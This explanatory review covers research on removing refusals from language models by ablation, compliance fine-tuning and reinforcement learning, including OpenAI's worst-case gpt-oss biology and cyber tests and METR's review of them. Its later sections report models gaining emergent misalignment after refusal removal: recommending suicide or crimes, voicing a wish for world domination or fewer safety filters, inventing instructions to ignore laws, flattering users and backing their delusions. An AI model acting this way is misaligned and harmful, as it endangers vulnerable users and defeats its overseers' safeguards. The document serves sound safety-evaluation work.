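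Ablation raised the 3-billion-parameter model's security score from 0.39 to 0.54 in the main experiment, but this rise could be due to chance. Ablating a random direction also raised the score, to 0.47, and in an earlier pilot on fewer tasks, ablation lowered the same model's score from 0.61 to 0.53. Thirty tasks are too few to detect a modest capability loss. The rise in unsafe compliance is more convincing, since ablating a random direction left it at 0.10. In a repeat of the experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, ablation again raised unsafe compliance, from zero to 0.53, and left the security score almost unchanged (0.46 to 0.47).

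Ablating four directions gave the highest score of any ablation without increasing unsafe compliance. This is surprising because Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating several directions removed more refusals than ablating one. The choice of prompts used to compute the directions may matter more than the number of directions.

The two best LoRA versions scored 0.87, far above the 0.55 that removing refusals could explain. They were trained on 240 security examples, separate from the test but similar in kind. The training must therefore have taught the models something, either about security or about the terms used for scoring. Results from the version trained only on general examples suggest the models learned the scoring terms, since its general score rose from 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks that the models had little reason to refuse. A small check that ran repaired code against unit tests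 was inconclusive. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model passed one task of four, and the two LoRA versions passed two.

An evaluator could reasonably report 0.87 as what the model can do after some training, but would be wrong to call it an ability the refusals had been hiding.

David and Gervais propose rules for what an evaluator can claim from such results. If refusals fall and the task score stays the same, the evaluator can say only that refusals fell. If the general score falls too, the method may have damaged the model. If a random direction has the same effect as the refusal direction, the effect is not specific to refusal. By these rules, their own single-direction ablation reduced refusals but did not demonstrably improve security performance.

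### Ablation and fine-tuning on six models

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared the two families of methods on three chat models and three related reasoning models. One version of each model was modified with weight orthogonalization, the permanent form of directional ablation, and the other with jailbreak-tuning, a form of compliance fine-tuning whose harmful examples also contain jailbreak instructions.

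The study measured hallucination by error rates on TruthfulQA and TofuEval. On TofuEval, each model summarised what people said about particular topics in council meetings, and GPT-4o judged whether anything in the summary was inconsistent with the transcript. Helpfulness is the average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following. The table gives percentages, in the order original / ablated / fine-tuned except in the last column.

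| Model | Refusals on StrongREJECT | TruthfulQA errors | TofuEval errors | Relative loss of helpfulness: ablated / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99 / 39 / 25 | 47 / 48 / 60 | 34 / 35 / 67 | 0.6 / 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 / 10 / 25 | 54 / 57 / 64 | 55 / 43 / 97 | 0.0 / 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81 / 22 / 51 | 51 / 54 / 60 | 31 / 31 / 78 | 0.3 / 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 81 / 71 / 35 | 52 / 55 / 60 | 39 / 37 / 69 | 5.4 / 2.8 |
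| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 45 / 26 / 22 | 59 / 65 / 66 | 25 / 23 / 91 | 1.1 / 14.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 39 / 27 / 29 | 55 / 60 / 61 | 23 / 27 / 51 | 5.5 / 14.9 |

On average, ablation raised the TruthfulQA error rate by 3.6 points and fine-tuning raised it by 8.9. The TofuEval error rate fell by 1.7 points after ablation and rose by 41.2 after fine-tuning. Helpfulness fell by 2.2% after ablation and by 13.4% after fine-tuning.

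Ablation's advantage was smaller in the reasoning models. In the two R1-Distill models, it raised TruthfulQA errors almost as much as fine-tuning did. In Qwen3-4B Thinking, it removed few refusals and still reduced helpfulness more than fine-tuning did. Ablation reduced helpfulness by at most 0.6% in the three chat models, but by more than 5% in two of the three reasoning models. This fits the larger losses researchers found on hard reasoning tests.

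The fine-tuning data probably caused much of the damage. Nearly all of it was book passages for the model to continue, with a small share of harmful requests and answers. Training a model to continue books may well make it follow instructions less closely and add invented material to summaries. Llama 3.1 8B's score for following instructions fell from 79.9% to 30.9% after fine-tuning but was 80.3% after ablation. The comparison does not include a version trained only on the book passages, which would show how much of the loss has nothing to do with refusals. The results are good evidence against this kind of fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence against fine-tuning on careful answers, which did well in the jailbreak tax study.

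The study also contains a better example than the security-task experiment of a model that complies more but performs worse. Fine-tuning cut the share of StrongREJECT requests that Qwen3-4B Thinking refused from 81% to 35%. But on 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, the share of its answers that a judge considered useful fell from 80.5% to 60.1%. An evaluator who ran only the cyberattack test would have concluded that the altered model was less dangerous than the original.

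### Equal compliance, unequal ability

In Halloran's comparison, the altered models differed in how often they still refused. Kabir and Tiganj largely removed that difference in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (2026). They altered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by ablation, by fine-tuning on 64 example answers, and by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to harmful requests instead of imitating examples, and training favoured the answers that a judge model rated most compliant. All three methods produced models that averaged at least about 4.5 out of 5 for harmful compliance.

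Their abilities were very different:

| Test and model | Original | Ablation | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 71.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 9.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 84.6 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 85.4 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 34.8 |
| HumanEval, Llama | 68.3 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen | 65.7 | 65.3 | 71.7 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag, Llama | 71.7 | 72.0 | 65.4 | 49.5 |

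Fine-tuning on examples nearly destroyed Llama's ability to solve arithmetic problems and write programs. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell much less. FAR.AI found a similar pattern, in which multiple-choice scores held up and written answers got worse, but the damage here is far greater.

Imitating examples does not always do this much harm. In 2023, Yang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 examples, and the models' average scores barely moved. The collapse therefore probably depends on the particular examples and how intensively the model trained on them. The collapse shows how badly a compliant variant can fail while passing a compliance test, but it is a poor estimate of how much ability a model loses through competent fine-tuning.

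Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score, from 55.0 to 45.0, compared with 50.8 after ablation. Its effect on refusals depended on the prompt. When Kabir and Tiganj asked the Qwen version to reflect on safety standards before answering, its average compliance fell from 4.99 to 1.53. The version fine-tuned on examples barely changed, from 4.54 to 4.29. A capability test whose instructions mention safety rules could therefore bring refusals back in one compliant variant and leave another largely unaffected.

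Attempts to repair a damaged variant can also bring refusals back. Halloran fine-tuned the six ablated models on a large set of ordinary requests and answers, and all of them refused more often afterwards. One reasoning model refused more often than it had before ablation. An evaluator who trains an ablated model further, to restore its skills or improve its performance on a test, has to measure its residual refusal again.

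## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Most of the researchers discussed so far altered other organisations' models, most of them small. In August 2025 OpenAI altered a large model of its own, gpt-oss-120b, before publishing the weights. The model has 117 billion parameters and reasons before it answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The first step removed nearly all refusals with little apparent loss of ability. After both steps, the model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, on most tests.

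### Two kinds of training

A developer can add filters to a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Developers of earlier open models estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that these developers tested the wrong version, because a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first.

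OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss by doing what an attacker might do. They assumed the attacker understood machine learning, could collect specialist data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Compliance fine-tuning, which the paper calls anti-refusal training, first produced a helpful-only model, which was then trained further in one dangerous field. A score that rises after the first step probably reflects an ability the model already had but that its refusals were hiding, while a rise after the second may mean the model learned something new. The paper gives scores at several stages of the biology work, so a reader can separate the two effects.

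### Rewarding compliance instead of imitating examples

Instead of giving the model example answers to imitate, OpenAI used reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own answers to unsafe requests, and training rewarded those that complied. In general terms, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase

expected reward = Σ p(y | x) × R(x, y)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, R is the reward for that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

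OpenAI published only an outline of its method, but an invented example shows how the simplest version of reinforcement learning works. A model answers the same request ten times, complying twice for a reward of 1 each time and refusing eight times for a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.2. Training weights each answer by its reward minus that average. Each compliant answer gets a weight of +0.8 and becomes more likely, while each refusal gets −0.2 and becomes less likely. If the model had refused all ten times, every weight would be zero and it would have learned nothing from that request.

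Because the model wrote the answers itself, it had no outside style to copy, such as the short, chatty style of FAR.AI's training examples. Training a reasoning model to imitate examples is also harder because the examples need suitable chains of thought as well as answers. OpenAI used the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models, and Wallace and colleagues say this largely preserved the model's reasoning.

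Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for complying could teach it to give willing but useless answers, because the reward does not require the answers to be correct.

Wallace and colleagues report that, with only slight adjustment of the training, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA. By contrast, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored lower on hard reasoning tests after ablation in most cases. The two results come from models of different sizes and different research teams, so they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning does less damage than ablation. OpenAI also did not try removing refusals by imitation, so the study can't show that reinforcement learning was the better choice. In Kabir and Tiganj's comparison, reinforcement learning did better than imitation, but their imitation-trained models were unusually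 bad.

### What each step added in biology

OpenAI measured biological ability with four main tests:

- Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people in the field rarely write down.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about creating a biological threat. A language model marks them against detailed rubrics.
- ProtocolQA describes a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake, along with the failed result, and asks how to fix it.
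- TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its procedures come from experts' own laboratory work and are not available online.

The table gives percentage scores. The fourth row adds the biology training, which used material such as expert-written questions and laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors. The expert figures are rough guides because OpenAI did not calculate them all the same way.

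| Version | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| With compliance training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| With compliance training and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| With compliance training, browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Helpful-only o3 with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
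| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36 |

The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused the questions, so the score did not measure its ability. After compliance training it scored 62.5, about three times the expert score. Browsing and biology training together added another 9.0 points. Most of the increase therefore came from removing refusals.

How much real danger the 62.5 reflects is unclear. The same model scored less than half the expert figure on ProtocolQA, so it was much better at writing about the subject than at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise describes the model as strong on textual questions but below the company's indicative thresholds for finding faults in complex procedures.

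The other three tests help show whether compliance training damaged the model's abilities, because the released model rarely or never refused their questions. Their scores changed by −1.0, −4.0 and +0.7 points after the training. The only sizeable change was the 4-point fall on ProtocolQA, which is about four of the test's 108 questions. Chance could plausibly explain it, but it is also 15% of the original score. A steady GPQA score doesn't rule out such a loss, since GPQA doesn't test whether a model can find faults in laboratory work.

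If the first step reduced the model's capability, some of the gain from the second step may only have made up for that loss. On ProtocolQA, browsing and biology training added 5.7 points to the helpful-only version's score, but comparing the first and fourth rows suggests that all the training raised the score by only 1.7 points. On Tacit Knowledge, browsing added 8.4 points and biology training only 0.3. Some of the gain from browsing may have come from what the model could look up rather than what it knew. This matters little for estimating the threat from an attacker with internet access, but it matters for studying what the model has learned.

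More training did not always raise the score. SecureBio supplied four further tests, including a text-only set of 101 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The helpful-only version scored 42.2% on that set without browsing, 38.2% with browsing, and 36.4% with both browsing and biology training. The total drop is only about six questions, so it may be noise. Still, an evaluator who tested only the most heavily trained version would have reported the lowest score. Testing every version and using the best result on each test is safer, though the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

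### Cybersecurity, where there were no refusals to remove

The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so compliance training could not raise its scores by removing refusals. Any improvement had to come from the second step.

The tests were mainly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty, and held back a professional-level set for the final test. On that set, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. The team also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and every model scored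 zero without hints.

Imitation training did not improve the results either. The researchers trained gpt-oss to reproduce successful solutions by a precursor of o3, both in their original form and reworded by gpt-oss in case the unfamiliar style was the obstacle. This result is weak evidence about using imitation to remove refusals, because the aim here was to teach a skill.

OpenAI attributes most of the model's failures to poor general skills as an agent. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Browsing also helped less than it did in biology. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found useful information by browsing in only 4%.

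Removing refusals did not change the scores in these tests, which means only that refusals were not limiting them. The model could still have hidden abilities that better tools or longer training might have revealed.

### The comparison with o3

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level, and it reports that its Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the adversarially trained gpt-oss.

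For the biology comparison, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3. They treated it as an upper bound on what attackers could get from the closed model by talking it out of refusals or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Refusals would have lowered o3's score on Gryphon Free Response and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

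The trained gpt-oss scored slightly below o3 on two of the biology tests, by 1.2 points on Tacit Knowledge and 0.5 on Gryphon Free Response. It was further behind on ProtocolQA (11.0 points) and TroubleshootingBench (6.5 points). The paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but its chart and the model card both show o3 ahead. On SecureBio's tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by 53.6% to 49.0% on knowledge of human pathogens and by 48.8% to 47.5% on molecular biology, but lost by 47.9% to 54.8% on questions that only a few specialists can answer. The paper describes the two models as comparable overall on SecureBio's tests.

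The comparison favoured gpt-oss in one respect, because o3 did not receive the extra biology training. That strengthens the finding that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3. But OpenAI did not test how much further training could improve o3. The argument that gpt-oss was below High depends partly on o3 being below High, so a mistake about o3 would weaken that argument.

The forum post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* makes this objection. It describes OpenAI's effort to elicit biological ability as low to moderate and says the results do not rule out High capability, although it tentatively supports the release. Its author put the chance that gpt-oss would be judged in retrospect to meet the High threshold at about 25%, compared with 35% for o3. These are one person's guesses, but the objection has some force because a test can show that one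 model is weaker than another without showing that either is safe.

Commenters on the post disagreed about the direction of the error. One thought that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks and that the model was much less capable in practice. Another, with laboratory experience, noted that written tests leave out manual skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. Removing refusals more thoroughly would not settle either question.

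### Other open models did not get the same training

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and concluded that its release would give attackers little they could not already get from another open model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the other models the same malicious fine-tuning or tools, and so underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. When the other models refused questions on Gryphon Free Response, the researchers used jailbreak prompts and sampled repeatedly to get answers that complied. Nikolić and colleagues found that such prompts can make a model's answers less accurate, which may also have lowered the other models' scores.

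The fairest comparison available uses the helpful-only gpt-oss without browsing, since the other models had no browsing either.

| Test | Helpful-only gpt-oss, no browsing | Highest score among the three other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 67.0 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) |
| Gryphon Free Response | 62.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| ProtocolQA | 22.5 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |

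On three of the four tests, at least one existing model already did as well as gpt-oss or better. Those models did not get the full training, which would probably have raised their scores, and this strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about added risk. It also means that their scores don't show how dangerous they could become. Finding that out for Kimi K2, for example, would require altering and testing Kimi K2 itself.

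The researchers recommend considering absolute risk as well as comparing each release with its rivals. A series of open models could reach a dangerous level of capability through small increases, even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR reviewed an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run of the method on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, which were limited to steps OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and classed six as highly urgent. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss.

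In one of its urgent recommendations, METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the adversarial training, and to specify which failures came from refusal and which from a lack of capability. OpenAI responded by including results for a version of the model that had received only compliance training.

These results answer most of METR's question. On Gryphon Free Response, the model's score rose from 0.0 to 62.5 when it stopped refusing, so refusals accounted for 62.5 points of the shortfall from a perfect score. The other 37.5 points presumably reflect mostly a lack of knowledge, but some could be due to damage from the compliance training. Comparing the two versions cannot separate these causes on a test that the original always refused. Results on the tests it did not refuse suggest that any damage was small.

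METR states that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. The table in METR's own review adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, none of one on safeguards and one of three requests for information. The difference may come from the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. (The totals in the model card, 11 of 22 recommendations adopted and nine of the 12 urgent ones, cover all three reviewers.)

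That recommendation asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had registered internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds or the reasons for them. Without those figures, an outside reader cannot work out how much hidden ability would change the decision. For example, if the ProtocolQA threshold was 30%, the trained model's score of 28.2% was too close to rely on, because compliance training may have lowered it by 4 points. A loss of that size would hardly matter if the threshold was near the expert score of 54%. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the experts.

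METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR says these conditions did not alter its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

### A floor for elicitation

The gpt-oss results show that testing a model after only removing its refusals gives a lower bound on its capability. The helpful-only version scored 67.0% on Tacit Knowledge, and the version with browsing scored 75.4%. An evaluator who only removed refusals would have reported the lower score, even though an attacker could easily have added a browser.

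The second step did not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities either, despite the phrase "worst-case" in the paper's title. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings. Their training sets were small and covered the fields unevenly, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agents used simple tools, while more elaborate systems that track progress and delegate tasks had worked better in other research. OpenAI likewise describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds.

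Repeated attempts are another way to get more from a model. OpenAI's main cybersecurity score counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. To estimate the effect of further attempts, the researchers fitted the curve

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If the attempts are independent, α is 1, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt would solve a challenge within 12 attempts 46% of the time. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, α is lower. At 0.5, the figure would be only 16%. For the professional challenges, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. An attacker searching public code for flaws in private could afford that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The same model can therefore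 have several defensible scores, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the attacker.

Some of the team's attempts to raise the scores failed, which is modest evidence that they were near the limit of those methods. Having the model answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. In cybersecurity, neither imitation training nor having the model choose among several next steps added more than four points.

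Compliance training also cannot restore knowledge that a model never acquired. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology material. To see whether the halving mattered, the researchers gave the same compliance training to o4-mini, which had seen the full amount. It and gpt-oss did about equally well in biology, so the reduction apparently had little effect. The researchers still say that further training on the filtered documents might increase gpt-oss's abilities.

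Evaluators should decide how far to go beyond compliance based on who will have access to the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its tests should include training in the domain being tested and good tools. If users can only send prompts to a closed model, testing a helpful-only version with good tools comes closer to showing the worst they could do, unless someone steals the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning.

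### Tests of later models

OpenAI's use of o3 as a yardstick reflects what models could do at the time. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the company's warning in December 2025 that its upcoming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported that the model succeeded in every attempt at two groups of tasks, one simulating network attacks and the other testing whether it could find and exploit vulnerabilities.

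Open models have advanced too. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the model's overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. An evaluator can no longer clear a leading open model for release by showing that it is weaker than o3.

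CAISI reported on GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its capabilities. The safeguards let the model help develop software exploits as an agent, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. CAISI measured only resistance to jailbreak prompts, and it cautions that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it resists such prompts. CAISI's safeguard results therefore describe the model as released, whereas OpenAI measured gpt-oss's performance after training it to comply and then to excel in a dangerous field.

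AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as the most cyber-capable closed models released four months earlier. If the closed models decline more of the tasks than the open model does, the comparison makes the open model seem closer to them in capability than it is. Testing helpful-only versions of the closed models would avoid this problem, as OpenAI did in biology by using a helpful-only o3.

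Refusals have also become harder to distinguish from answers. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off its external biology filter but had not removed the model's own refusals. On a set of nine protein-design tasks, the model often said it could not help, then offered an "alternative" that partly or fully solved the original task. For several tasks, its average score was higher than the share of attempts it did not refuse.

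The simple formula, compliance rate times accuracy, cannot produce such a result because it gives refused attempts a score of zero. A more general version is

score = c × a + (1 − c) × b

where c is the share of attempts without a refusal, a is the average score on those attempts, and b is the average score on attempts that contain a refusal. Suppose c is 0.30, a is 0.60 and b is 0.25. The score is 0.18 + 0.175 = 0.355. An evaluator who assumed that refusals earn nothing and divided by the compliance rate would get an accuracy of 118%.

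SecureBio's refusal correction avoided that error by excluding every attempt that contained a refusal statement, whatever followed it. This left few attempts on most of the tasks and none on one, where the model had refused every time. SecureBio concluded that the high refusal rate made it difficult to judge the model's ability on these tasks.

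## Side effects in helpful-only Claude and Qwen models

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply so that it could measure what the model was able to do. Evaluators also run propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do, for example whether it lies, seeks power or gives dangerous advice that nobody asked for. In June 2026, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reported that helpful-only models, which answer everything, often differ from the ordinary versions in other ways too. If evaluators use one helpful-only model for both kinds of test, some of these differences can lower the capability score, while others mainly distort the propensity test.

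### Leftover refusals, regret and agreement

The researchers, who worked within the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, tested five models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx, a public helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and an ablated Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. The training details of most of these models are not public, so the researchers could not work out why the side effects differed so much.

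Most of the models complied with nearly all harmful requests. However, the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests in StrongREJECT and several other tests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini also still refused in some subject areas.

Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret after giving a harmful response, and called it inappropriate, when the researchers asked them about it. This doesn't matter in a test of single questions. In a long task, a model that regrets its last step might abandon the work or undo it, though the study did not test for this. Regret would also confuse an evaluator who interviewed the model about its values, because the model would claim to hold one set of values and act on another.

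Most of the five models, including the ablated Qwen, also supported users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that training a model not to refuse can generalise into not questioning absurd statements. The drop on TruthfulQA after ablation may be related. Such agreement could lower capability scores on questions that contain a mistake. For example, if a user wrongly blames a reagent for a failed experiment, an agreeable model may agree even though the original model would have found the real fault.

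The helpful-only models unexpectedly kept complying with harmful requests when system prompts told them to be harmless and refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. This is convenient for capability testing because a stray safety instruction won't bring the refusals back, as happened with one of Kabir and Tiganj's models. But it suggests that the training broke the models' ability to refuse instead of teaching them to follow instructions. Evaluators also can't use such a model to measure how well a system prompt protects the released version.

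### Answers that replace refusals

Removing a model's refusals does not always reveal the information it was withholding. Qwen models refuse many questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, or answer them from the party's point of view. One of the study's authors told a reader that the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of such questions and gave a pro-party answer to another 72.5%. The ablated version refused none and gave a pro-party answer to 96.5%.

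The edit removed every refusal, but the share of other answers fell from 6.5% to 3.5%. That drop is small and may be noise, but the edit clearly did not increase the share. An evaluator who looked only at the refusal rate would call the edit a complete success, and one who then marked the answers for accuracy might conclude that the model did not know the facts. The helpful-only Claude models, which started without this training, refused or slanted at most 6.7% of their answers.

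The models in *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) also lost some measured ability. Zhao and Dong altered several open-weight models with a recipe that they call relatively simple but did not publish. The table gives their percentage scores for three of the models, all with reasoning switched on. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, and LiveMathBench has 64 mathematics problems.

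| Model | Refusals | IFEval | GPQA | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 0 | 71.1 → 68.6 | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 → 0 | 73.2 → 69.9 | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89 → 0 | 70.9 → 70.0 | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |

Zhao and Dong describe the loss as minor. Chance could explain several of the drops, especially in mathematics, but all nine scores fell, so some of the loss is probably real. The 32-billion-parameter model that the June 2026 study used lost about 6% of its original GPQA score and 8% of its mathematics score.

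### Misalignment that nobody trained for

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned to do one narrow bad thing starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. One of their models, trained on incorrect car advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

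Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal in 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Compliance fine-tuning could plausibly cause it, since the training data consist of harmful answers, but evaluators can't assume that it will.

Jinx behaved worst of the five models in the June 2026 study. On eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, it recommended crimes and dangerous acts, expressed a wish for world domination, and sometimes invented system instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely. In those answers, it usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could help users better. The researchers consider this a natural generalisation from training against refusals, and think it would be dangerous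 in a very capable model. The ablated Qwen also showed some misalignment.

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found a milder case in a helpful-only GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. OpenAI made the model by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for answering every query. The researchers gave it 44 prompts, and a judge model rated 7% of its answers as misaligned, meaning that they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

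About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide, with instructions, to users who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their lives. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. OpenAI had trained the model to provide insults and self-harm instructions on request, and the model had apparently learned to give them without being asked for them.

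Wang and colleagues say the model was not generally misaligned, and the behaviour was more concentrated than the low average suggests. Four of the 44 prompts came from vulnerable users. If all the answers recommending suicide were replies to those four prompts, nearly 40% of the replies to them recommended it (3.5% of all answers divided by 9.1% of prompts). With a different set of questions, the average could have been close to zero or far above 7%.

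When the researchers fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o further on ordinary human-written data, its misalignment score rose in some cases, to as much as three times the original level, mostly because it gave more answers of the same kinds. They don't know whether this happens in other models. The result matters to evaluators who remove refusals and then train the model in one field, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, because the second step can change the model's behaviour as well as its skill.

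### Is the compliance data to blame?

The June 2026 study trained its own models because the history of most existing ones was unknown. It started with Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models with about 30 and 35 billion parameters. The basic recipe combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on compliance with harmful requests, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

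These models developed many of the same faults. They flattered users, ignored system prompts that told them to refuse, and very often expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers. Misalignment generally increased with further training. In Haiku it was subtle, and mostly showed up as expressed wishes for greater capabilities.

As a control, the researchers repeated the supervised stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the harmful requests and answers. The resulting models still complied with few harmful requests, and the researchers saw no egregious misalignment. This is good evidence that the content of the compliance data caused the side effects, rather than fine-tuning itself. But the control did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much that stage contributed.

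In one experiment, the amount of misalignment also depended on which model wrote the training answers. The team trained a Qwen model on three sets of answers to the same prompts, each from a different model, and kept only answers judged harmful. A reader who had spent a week on similar experiments reported that neutral, plainly worded answers caused much less misalignment than eager or obedient ones. The same reader found that ablation left a model's other tendencies mostly unchanged but did not remove every refusal. These findings are informal, and the one about ablation fits poorly with the misalignment the team saw in the ablated Qwen, but the one about style would be easy to test. If it holds, evaluators could avoid some of the damage by rewriting their training answers in a neutral style.

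Starting from a base model, which has had no safety training, did not solve the problem. After the team taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, some still often refused harmful requests. Compliance training also tended to cause more misalignment in base models than in models already trained to be harmless.

### Teaching a consistent character

The researchers attribute these side effects to simple compliance training, which removes the habit of refusing without replacing it. The model learns to answer harmful requests without learning what kind of assistant would do so, so it falls into regret, flattery or malice. Their remedy was character training, which teaches a model a coherent personality and set of values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues had published an open method for this in *Open Character Training* (2025) and used it to give three open-weight models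 eleven personas, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones.

The team wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act. It covers matters such as obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals and answering politically sensitive questions objectively. They used it in two ways:

- The first version added conversations about the constitution to both stages of training. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rewarded answers that agreed with it.
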